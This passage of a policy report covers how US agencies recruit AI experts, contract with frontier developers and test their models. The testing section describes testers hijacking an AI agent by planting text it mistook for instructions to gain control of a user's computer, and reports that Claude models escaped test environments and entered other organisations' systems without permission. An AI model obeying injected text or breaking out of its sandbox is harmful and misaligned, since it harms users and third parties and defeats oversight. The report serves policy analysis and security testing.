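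Members serve at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, and can work remotely. They advise senior officers on AI and cybersecurity. The Army says they have joined brainstorming sessions on munitions supply chains, investment in the defence industry, autonomous systems and defences against drones. A general could learn a lot from these sessions about which technical promises to believe. But 14 days a year is too little time to adapt a model to the Army's databases, so the unit does little to relieve the shortage of people who do that kind of work.

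### Company engineers inside agencies

An engineer who stays on a company's payroll but works inside an agency can do that work. The engineer knows the current model, keeps a normal salary and can ask colleagues for help with anything that isn't secret. Small Wars Journal (2026) refers to such an arrangement between Anthropic and the NSA, in which AI specialists with clearances help the agency evaluate commercial models and make them more secure.

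That passing reference is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how many engineers are involved or on what terms. If it is accurate, the arrangement is striking because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which spent much of 2026 removing Anthropic's models from its classified networks.

Small Wars Journal also suggests that NSPM-11 extends the idea to the whole national security enterprise. The memorandum's wording is more modest. Its partnerships against AI theft could involve joint work, but it doesn't require companies to place engineers inside agencies.

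### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

In section 5(b) of NSPM-11, the White House gave OPM's director 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who would help with national security problems as needed. The aim is to have experts ready before an emergency.

The reserve does not appear to exist yet, as the administration does not seem to have announced any members, budget or rules by early December. Officials may still have met the deadline, since they only had to start work, and they could be preparing parts of the reserve in secret. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that, the day after the deadline, President Trump named Kupor, who is responsible for the reserve, as one of four leaders of this new AI task force. The appointment gives Kupor more influence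 over AI policy.

The Institute for Law & AI had proposed something similar seven months before the memorandum. Under its plan, the government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods. Reservists would have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. If hackers stole a frontier model's weights, a cleared reservist could start helping within days, while an expert hired after the theft might not arrive until the hackers had sold copies.

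A reserve of outside experts would be hard to staff because companies would need the same people in the same week as the government. If a model were stolen from OpenAI, for example, the company would be reluctant to lend out its best security engineers. A useful reserve would therefore need people from several companies, as well as from universities and from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND, where more of the staff already have clearances.

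### Conflicts of interest

Most of these routes let people advise the government while they keep ties to a company that sells to it. Sankar, a Palantir executive, became an Army officer in June 2025. Less than two months later, the Army announced an agreement that let it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years. Nothing public suggests that Sankar had any part in the deal, which combined 75 existing contracts. But a competitor could reasonably worry about what Palantir learns when he discusses the Army's future needs with generals.

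Three rules are meant to contain the problem:

- It is a crime for federal employees to take a substantial part in a particular matter, such as a contract, that would directly affect their own finances or those of an outside employer.
- After they leave, they can never represent anybody before the government on a specific contract or project that they worked on in office.
- People who serve no more than 130 days a year can be "special government employees". They face somewhat lighter rules and can keep drawing a company salary, but the first two rules still apply to them. Reserve officers generally fall into this group while they are training.

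The rules work best for individual contracts. A Palantir executive who helped the Army choose between Palantir and a competitor would be breaking the law. An executive who told generals to spend more on commercial software would probably not be, although Palantir would benefit from that too. Much of Detachment 201's work is closer to the second case.

Outsiders find it hard to check for conflicts of interest. Levinthal (2026) reported in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* that Michael Obadal, the Army's undersecretary, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX shares on the day the company went public. The Army said there was no conflict, and SpaceX has no Army contracts, though it does billions of dollars of business with the rest of the Pentagon. The public knows about the purchase because officials as senior as Obadal must publish their trades. A lieutenant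 colonel with large holdings in technology companies normally doesn't have to.

These rules mostly don't cover contractors. An Anthropic engineer working at the NSA as a contractor could help evaluate Anthropic's own model without breaking the law that covers federal employees. The White House budget office tells agencies to keep enough of their own experts to judge a contractor's work and come up with alternatives, but an agency that turned to contractors because it had no experts will struggle to do that.

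Stricter rules would make it harder for governments to recruit AI researchers from companies. Many of these researchers receive much of their pay in company shares, which can create a conflict of interest as soon as they are granted, even before the researchers can sell them. Few would give up those shares for a month of government work. A reasonable compromise is to let company staff diagnose technical problems and leave purchasing decisions to permanent officials or to academics on temporary assignment who have no shares at stake.

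### How Britain recruits

The British government has relied more on hiring specialists. In June 2023 it asked Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a taskforce on frontier AI, which became AISI. Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher working full time in the responsible department. By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, including senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That was about five times CAISI's total staff.

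Money explains only part of this. AISI has advertised salaries of up to £145,000 (a little under $200,000), more than half of it an allowance on top of normal civil service pay. That is more than the American limit for outside experts but far below what a top laboratory pays. AISI could also offer researchers a clear mission, colleagues they respected and the chance to test models before release. In its job advertisements, it has invited applications from people who don't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules, which an agency doing mostly classified work could not easily do.

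Britain was stricter about Hogarth's conflict of interest than the US Army has been about its reservists' conflicts. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, and agreed to give up his personal holdings in those that built frontier models. A government can more easily ask this of one prominent chairman than of dozens of engineers.

### Immigration

In NSM-25, the Biden White House made it a national security priority to help foreign AI specialists enter and work in the United States. It told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use their legal powers to attract such people, and asked for faster visa processing. It also ordered a study of the AI labour market, published in January 2025, which found that 59% of the AI-related doctorates American universities awarded in 2022 went to non-citizens.

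President Trump cancelled this policy along with the rest of NSM-25, and the White House put nothing about immigration in NSPM-11. Trump had already made recruitment from abroad more expensive in September 2025, when he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa applications for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main work visa for skilled staff. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. China introduced a new visa for young scientists and engineers a few weeks after Trump imposed the fee.

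The fee matters less to frontier companies than to other employers. It adds a tenth to the first-year cost of a researcher paid $1 million, but can more than double the cost for a university hiring a junior researcher. Universities and non-profits are also the only places from which agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

A foreign government could put pressure on a researcher whose family still lives there, which is a security reason for caution. But turning specialists away sends some of them to work for competitors. Looser visa rules would help American companies almost immediately and the agencies much later, because immigrants usually have to hold permanent residence for five years before they can become citizens, and they can't apply for a clearance until they do.

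## Contracts and other legal instruments

An agency that wants to use a company's chips, models or engineers needs a legal instrument, a type of agreement or order authorized by statute. The instrument largely determines how soon work can start, who owns the results, and how much Congress and the public can learn about the work.

### Procurement contracts

The government uses procurement contracts to buy goods or services for its own use. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires an open competition unless an exception applies, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) supplies the standard clauses. An agency publishes its requirements, companies bid, and officials score the bids against criteria they announced beforehand. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

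The standard clauses favour the government, which can end a contract "for convenience" at any time if it pays for the work done, or "for default" if the supplier fails to deliver. Suppliers generally can't end the contract themselves. On large contracts for non-commercial products, they must also follow federal cost accounting standards, which let officials check that the price reflects real costs. Many technology companies have never kept accounts this way and don't want to.

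Software that a company wrote with its own money remains the company's property, and the government gets a licence. If the government paid for all of the development, it normally gets unlimited rights to use, copy and share the result. A commercial model that an agency has paid to adapt combines privately and publicly funded work, so the parties have to settle the rights in the contract.

### Other transaction agreements

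An other transaction agreement is a legally binding contract that falls outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and most procurement law. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that officials call it an agreement only to distinguish it from a procurement contract. It can take many forms, including a joint venture or a consortium. In 1989 Congress gave DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, the power to use these agreements, and it later extended that power to the whole Department of Defense. Section 4021 of title 10 of the US Code covers research, and section 4022 covers prototypes and the production that follows them.

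A "prototype" need not be a new machine. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the term includes a pilot or a novel use of commercial technology for defence, so adapting an existing chatbot qualifies. The project must also meet one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional" defence contractor or a non-profit research institution takes a significant part.
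- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official certifies that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

"Nontraditional" mostly means that a company has not recently held a contract under the full cost accounting standards, so even very large companies can qualify. Microsoft counted as nontraditional when it received $1.7 billion through these agreements between 2021 and 2024.

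The two sides negotiate nearly everything else, including ownership, payment and how to end the agreement. Larger agreements need more senior approval. For agreements above $100 million, the head of the buying office must certify in writing that the agreement is essential to the prototype's success. For those above $500 million, the department must also give Congress's defence committees 30 days' notice.

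The department can give participants the production work without another competition if it chose them competitively and they complete the prototype successfully. The competition for a small prototype project can therefore decide who gets a very large production contract.

### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop ways for AI agents to carry out military and administrative work. CDAO (2025) called the deals "contract awards" without naming the instrument. But a month earlier, the Pentagon's notice of OpenAI's award had described it as a prototype other transaction agreement, and Anthropic used the same term for its own award. Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts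 to Develop National Security* that the contracts were to run for two years.

The $200 million was a ceiling, and the department committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signature, according to the June notice. Even the full amount would be small by a frontier developer's standards, but the companies would also learn what the armed forces needed, and a successful prototype could lead to a production contract awarded without competitive bidding.

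By making four awards of $200 million each, the CDAO kept a choice of suppliers for that later stage. Each award was also small enough that the department did not have to give Congress the 30 days' notice that a single $800 million agreement would have required. Nothing suggests that the department split the money to avoid giving notice, and it makes sense to try several models at once.

The CDAO presented the awards as proof that the Pentagon could buy "at the speed of emerging technology". That fairly described the intention, but the CDAO did not say in its announcement how long the awards had taken to negotiate, what each company would deliver, or how officials would judge success. The test for success matters a great deal because the Pentagon can give a company that passes it a production contract without competition.

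### What auditors found

The Pentagon's use of these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Prototypes accounted for over $16 billion of the 2024 total. The department could not say how many of the prototypes had led to anything the armed forces used.

It tracked production under other transaction agreements, but had no reliable way to track prototypes that moved to ordinary contracts. Officials identified these contracts manually, and for fiscal year 2023 they listed 48 that had supposedly grown out of prototypes. GAO found that only seven were ordinary production contracts and that most of the rest were other transaction agreements. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form.

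The department also had trouble tracking which companies did the work. About half of its prototype money from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, where a management organisation receives the money and passes most of it to members. In the two most recent years, 395 of the 2,431 relevant records named the management organisation instead of the company doing the work. About 94% of all the money went to agreements with significant participation by nontraditional companies, but the department did not know how much of it those companies received. In most of the weapons projects GAO examined, the main contractor was an established company such as Lockheed Martin or Raytheon.

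In the best-known dispute over a follow-on award, Oracle protested after the Army gave its rival REAN Cloud a production agreement for cloud computing in 2018 without competition. GAO found that the Army had exceeded its authority because it had not given adequate notice that a production deal might follow and had signed before the prototype was finished, according to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracting. Congress has since removed the need for notice, so a company that ignores a small prototype competition may now also miss a large production contract without being warned that one might follow.

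GAO auditors can normally examine a company's records when an agreement is worth more than $5 million. That rule doesn't apply to a company that, in the previous year, made no other agreement allowing a government audit, which could exempt an AI developer new to federal work. The research section of the U.S. Code also lets the department withhold a company's confidential bid papers from public-records requests for five years.

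Congress may now find it harder to question the companies directly. On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their dealings with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If the administration applies the order to other transaction agreements, senators will depend on the Pentagon to find out what an AI company promised it.

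### Whether speed justifies the risks

Supporters of other transaction agreements cite their use during the pandemic. By March 2021, three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion through these agreements to fight Covid-19, and GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) reports that speed was a major reason for using them. Agreements to develop vaccines took between 27 days and eight months to award.

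Defence officials described similar time savings on weapons. Companies typically submitted proposals one to two months after a request, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. Space Force officials cut two or three months from an expected five-month selection process, partly by letting companies present their proposals in person. Officials could also discuss draft terms with companies during the process, which the rules for ordinary competitions mostly prevent.

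But the fast cases may not be typical. The projects GAO examined took from about one month to 16 months to award, and the Pentagon's guide says it is a myth that these agreements are always faster. When every term is open to negotiation, lawyers can spend a long time on each one. Some offices have turned down requests for production agreements because they lacked staff experienced enough to write them.

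How quickly an agreement is signed is also a poor predictor of whether the product will work. In 2018 the Pentagon awarded a prototype agreement for a background-check system, which it planned to deploy fully in 2019. The project was repeatedly delayed and had cost $324 million under its production agreement by April 2025. GAO attributed the failure of another project, a long-range howitzer, to immature technology rather than the type of agreement.

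Ten of the 18 weapons projects GAO studied had moved, or planned to move, from a prototype agreement to ordinary contracts. Their officials liked flexibility while they were working out what to build, and wanted more control over costs once they knew. One official who had signed a production agreement thought the government would have got a better deal under the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

That division is sensible, and it weakens the defence of the rest of the system. Urgency can justify starting quickly with several companies. It is a weaker reason for awarding production work without competition, because by then the agency has had a year or two to prepare a competition. It does not excuse the poor records, since an official can note which prototype led to which contract without delaying either. The Trump administration still made other transaction agreements the default for Pentagon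 software projects in March 2025, before the department had fixed its tracking.

### Research agreements, consortia and federal research centres

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, lets a federal laboratory and an outside organisation share staff, equipment and results. The U.S. Code (2016) traces CRADAs to the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980. The laboratory can give its partner almost anything except money, but the partner can pay the laboratory. Each side normally owns what its own people invent. The partner can get an option on an exclusive licence to the laboratory's inventions, and the government keeps a free licence for its own use. CRADAs therefore suit companies that want access to government scientists or data more than payment.

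Grants and cooperative agreements pay for work that serves a public purpose, such as a university's research on how neural networks fail. Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency uses a cooperative agreement when it expects to be substantially involved in the work, for example by helping to choose the experiments, and a grant when it does not. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities can usually keep the inventions that come out of either, while the government gets a free licence to use them.

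A research consortium is a group of organisations that carries out or bids for work in a shared field. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduces members' exposure to antitrust lawsuits when they do research together, as they do in SEMATECH and the Genesis Mission Consortium. Most Pentagon consortia work more like pools of bidders. Officials can send a request to all 1,262 members of one aviation and missile consortium and make awards to a few. This is convenient for the agency, but a company that isn't a member may never see the request.

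Federally funded research and development centres are private organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor. RAND runs several, and contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories as such centres. Section 4126 of title 10 of the US Code governs the Pentagon's use of them, alongside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A centre gets access to sensitive government and company data that an ordinary supplier would not see. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with companies for ordinary federal work. Because a centre has no rival model to sell, it could help an agency check an AI company's claims.

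### The AI Cyber Challenge

In a prize competition, an agency announces a problem and pays whoever solves it best. Section 4025 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (2021) authorizes the Pentagon to award technology prizes.

DARPA used a competition of this kind to find out whether AI could repair the software that hospitals, water companies and others depend on. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from August 2023 to August 2025, teams built systems that searched code for security flaws and fixed them without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated access to their models. DARPA offered $29.5 million in all, including $1 million each for small companies to enter and $2 million each for seven finalists.

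In the final, the seven systems searched about 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of those flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won $4 million. The security firms Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million.

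The prize fund was about a seventh of the ceiling on one of the July 2025 awards, and the finalists released their systems for anyone to use. The Pentagon knows from a public test how well each system performed. Outsiders know less than that about the prototypes from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a prize works only if the agency can define success in advance and share the problem with outsiders. Contestants also risk losing, and these teams might not have entered without the donated models and early payments.

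### Loans and equity stakes

A loan or an equity stake puts public money into a company's capacity to produce something, in return for repayment or shares. The main defence statute for this is Title III of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. It authorises loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, purchases and advance commitments to buy, once the president or an agency has determined that the production is essential to national defence. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for a single shortfall also need an act of Congress.

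In July 2025 the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines the rare-earth metals used in magnets. A month later the government agreed to take almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants under the CHIPS Act. The government has not used the Defense Production Act to take a similar stake in a frontier AI developer. It would probably be hard to argue that companies raising tens of billions of dollars privately need public money to produce models. The case would be stronger for a secure data centre with no civilian customers.

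"Essential to national defence" has become a loose test. Congress set aside $1 billion in 2025 for purchases under the Defense Production Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists planned awards of up to $425 million for coal plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Together, these four could use 59% of the money. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would limit equity investments under the Act.

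### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Act lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. The company still gets paid, and the Act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays as a result. Wilfully refusing is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

The president need only judge that the order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The test is stricter for controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, such as rationing AI chips between companies. The president must then find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing considerable hardship.

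These powers apply more easily to computing capacity than to models. A cloud company already rents out chips, so a priority order only changes who gets them first. The government's legal authority to force a developer to retrain a model, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic in February 2026, is much less certain. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that a version of its model without its usual restrictions is a new product. The government could reply that it is asking for the same model on different terms, and no court has settled the question.

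Congress has also narrowed the Act. The original law let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The president therefore can't use the Act to seize a company's model weights.

The remaining powers last only as long as Congress keeps renewing them. They lapsed in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, as part of a stopgap funding law that the president signed in early September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, some provisions never expire, including one that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the government and each other, with some protection from antitrust law. If the Act lapsed again, the government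 could still use that provision to bring AI developers together against a common threat, but could no longer order them to put its work first.

The House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit may restrain presidents less than it appears to, since they can declare national emergencies themselves and often do.

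### How the instruments compare

The terms of an individual agreement can differ from these usual patterns.

| Instrument | Speed | Who owns the results | Competition | Public disclosure | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Often most of a year, or weeks under an existing contract | The company keeps private work, and the government gets broad rights in what it alone funded | Required, with exceptions | Supplier and value | The government at any time, the company rarely |
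| Other transaction agreement | About 1 to 16 months | Negotiable | Expected for prototypes, optional for production | Supplier and value, with gaps for consortia | Negotiable, and some let either side withdraw |
| CRADA | Weeks to months | Each side owns its own inventions | Not required | Little | Usually either side, with notice |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | Months | Usually the recipient | Usual | Recipient, value and most findings | The agency under the award's terms, the recipient by giving up the money |
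| Research consortium | Fast once it exists | Set by its agreement | Often among members only | Members, but not always who does the work | Set by its rules |
| Federal research centre | Fast for an existing centre | The government usually gets broad rights | Usually none for each task | Some reports | The sponsor can end or decline to renew the agreement |
| Prize | A year or more | Usually the contestants | Open contest | Rules, winners and often results | Contestants can drop out |
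| Loan or equity stake | Months | The company | Often none | Larger deals go to Congress | Repayment or sale of the shares |
| Priority order | Days to weeks | The order does not change ownership | None | Little | The government can cancel, the company can refuse only on narrow grounds |

### One model under three instruments

Suppose the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military and the intelligence agencies, wants a frontier model that can spot new missile shelters in classified images. The technical work would be much the same under any legal instrument. Analysts would label several thousand images. Engineers with clearances would then fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on those examples, using computers approved for secret material. The analysts would then test it on images not used in training.

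**Under a procurement contract**, the agency might wait three to six months for proposals and take another five to choose between them, so work would start after eight to 11 months. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The agency should therefore specify the accuracy it needs, such as finding 95% of the shelters with few false alarms, and leave the choice of model open. It would get a licence to the original model and could require full rights to the adaptation. Losing bidders could protest, and the agency could end the contract at any time.

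**Under an other transaction agreement**, proposals might take one to two months and selection two to three, so work would start after three to five months. That would save five or six months, which is about how far China usually lags behind the best American models. These figures come from a few weapons and space projects, however, and arguments with an AI company's lawyers over ownership could take up all the time saved. The agency would have to negotiate for every right, including the right to keep running the model if the company withdrew. It could pay two companies to build competing prototypes and give the better one the production work without a new competition. There would be less oversight, because GAO does not normally review protests about how an agency chose between proposals for these agreements.

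**Under a CRADA**, the two sides might start within a few months, without a competition. The agency would provide images, analysts and secure computers, but it could not pay the company. Six months' work by ten engineers, at $1 million a year each, would cost the company $5 million. It might accept that to learn how its model fails on an unfamiliar kind of image. But a CRADA is for research and gives the company no right to a sale afterwards. If the model worked, the agency would need another instrument before hundreds of analysts could rely on the model, and could still face the eight-to-11-month wait.

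Ownership of the adapted model may matter less than it seems. Whatever the agreement said, the company could not take a model trained on secret images back to its own offices, because the weights might reveal what the images showed. Even if the agency owned the whole adaptation, it couldn't use it with a competitor's model, since changes to one model's weights don't work in another. The agency can reuse the labelled images and the test results, and with them it could have a second company's model fine-tuned and compared within weeks.

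The agency should probably start with an other transaction agreement and two companies. Before either company begins work, the agency should put in writing its rights to the images and tests, the accuracy that counts as success, and a maximum price for production. A company will have much less reason to agree to these terms once analysts use its model every day.

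## Testing models and sharing warnings

A company that lets a government test its unreleased model usually gets no money for it. It gives up engineers' time and often supplies a version of the model without the usual safeguards, so that testers can see what it could do for someone who got past them. It also risks a leak or being asked to delay the release. In return, it gets testers who know things its own staff aren't legally allowed to know. A developer can hire good biologists and hackers, but it can't check whether an answer about warhead design is dangerously accurate, because the correct answer is secret.

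Testing agreements let the government see a model's new abilities before release. If a model is much better than its predecessor at breaking into networks, agencies that learn this a month early can spend that month repairing their own systems. The agreements don't give them the power to stop the release.

### Which agency tests for what

The American AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a trade news site. Two months later, the White House divided up the work in section 3.3 of NSM-25:

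| Agency | Risks | Kind of testing | First task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (AI Safety Institute) | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own | Unclassified | Test at least two frontier models within 180 days |
| NSA (AI Security Center) | Offensive hacking | Classified | Be ready to test within 120 days |
| Energy (National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA) | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Both | Be ready to test within 120 days |
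| Energy and Homeland Security, with the institute | Chemical and biological weapons | Classified | Plan future tests within 210 days |

Agencies had 30 days to pass their results to the institute, which would tell the developer about any serious danger and recommend fixes. The NNSA also had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test models as supplied and after changes such as fine-tuning. Testing altered models matters because someone who stole the weights could alter them too.

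The TRAINS Taskforce brings together experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

President Trump cancelled the instructions in NSM-25, but the agreements with companies survived. CAISI renegotiated the first two, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is a lot for a body that had about 20 staff a few months earlier. Its leadership was also unsettled. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic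 employee, reportedly lasted four days as director before Chris Fall took over.

### What joint tests found

In September 2025 OpenAI described a test of ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for a user. CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two software flaws that seemed useless at first because other protections blocked an attacker from exploiting them. The testers got past those protections by also hijacking the model, which means planting text that an agent will read and mistake for instructions.

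The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

Britain's AISI tested whether people could get around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models that would answer harmful questions. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which OpenAI used to strengthen the safeguards.

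Nuclear testing is harder to arrange because neither side can show the other its data. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the two then built a classifier, a program that flags conversations in which someone seems to be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. The NNSA could not hand over weapons secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. They worked around this in stages:

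1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff. The list distinguished worrying questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless.
3. The NNSA compared the classifier's verdicts with the right answers, and Anthropic corrected the mistakes.

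On a test set of more than 300 artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. But the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of around 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations. Even if 300 of the prompts had been harmless, a classifier with a 1% rate would have had a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of flagging none of them.

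Anthropic ran the classifier on real conversations and found false alarms, some of them in discussions of news from the Middle East. A second check of related conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's own testing team who did not know it was running.

Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the companies, which have good reason to publicise successes. A classified test that went badly would probably stay secret. The cases are good evidence that joint testing can fix real flaws, but they don't show how often it does.

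### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), from New Hampshire's public radio station, describes how this alarmed officials and led the White House to back some safety measures. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, sets out a voluntary process:

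1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can ask for a decision while they are still building the model.
2. A developer that opts in gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.
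4. The developer releases the model to the public when it wants to. The order does not authorise any licence or approval requirement.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the wait for a public release can be longer. If the partners had the model for six weeks, the government would see it about ten weeks before the public did. The actual delay might be much shorter, since the developer could use the same weeks for its own tests.

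NSPM-11, which President Trump signed three days later, does not provide for the 30-day access, although some press reports, such as Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), say it does.

The companies had a good deal of influence over the order. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to shelve the order, even though it would not have created a licensing system. OpenAI supported the order, which the president eventually signed.

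Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials finished the detailed framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House went through it with selected companies on 4 August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

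Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework's contents. The framework covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

Leaving out open models is odd, because a company can patch or withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. The omission matters less while the best open models come from China, whose developers probably wouldn't volunteer. It would matter a great deal if an American company released an open model as good at hacking as Mythos.

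Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results but leaves the developer less time to act on them. Late testing also does little about accidents during development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

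### Secrecy and who does the testing

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticises the framework for not disclosing its criteria or naming its partners. Smaller AI developers are also unhappy with it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics think the US government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn what worries the NSA. Keeping the rules for choosing partners secret is much harder to justify. A security firm that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has a commercial advantage, and those competitors should be able to find out how to qualify.

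The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE act as assessors, because they don't depend on money from the developers, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, but publishing the criteria would require almost no time or money.

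CAISI, which already had agreements with the main developers, has only a minor part in the new process. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the reports, arguing that the need to evaluate frontier AI would only grow (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI still published its joint findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any pause was short or limited to other work.

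### Warnings about hackers and thieves

Government agencies also warn AI companies about threats to the companies themselves. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 ordered partnerships against AI theft, which the White House wanted in place by 3 October 2026. Besides sharing intelligence, the agencies may help protect data centres and do security research that companies can't do alone. They may also offer AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors get.

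The NSA already offers those contractors a free service that blocks their computers from connecting to internet addresses known to belong to hackers. The NSA can block an address without revealing how it learned about it, and the contractor's staff don't need security clearances. A warning that a particular employee is working for a foreign government is harder to pass on, because it might expose the source.

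Companies can warn the government too, because they can see how people misuse their models. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude against about 30 organisations and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It closed the accounts and alerted the victims and the authorities.

AI can also leave the maintainers of a widely used program with many duplicate reports, because several companies' models may find the same flaw. In June, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the searches, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which to fix first. The Next Web reports that the White House has also launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate cyber defence that uses AI.

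### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into systems in unintended ways.
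- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
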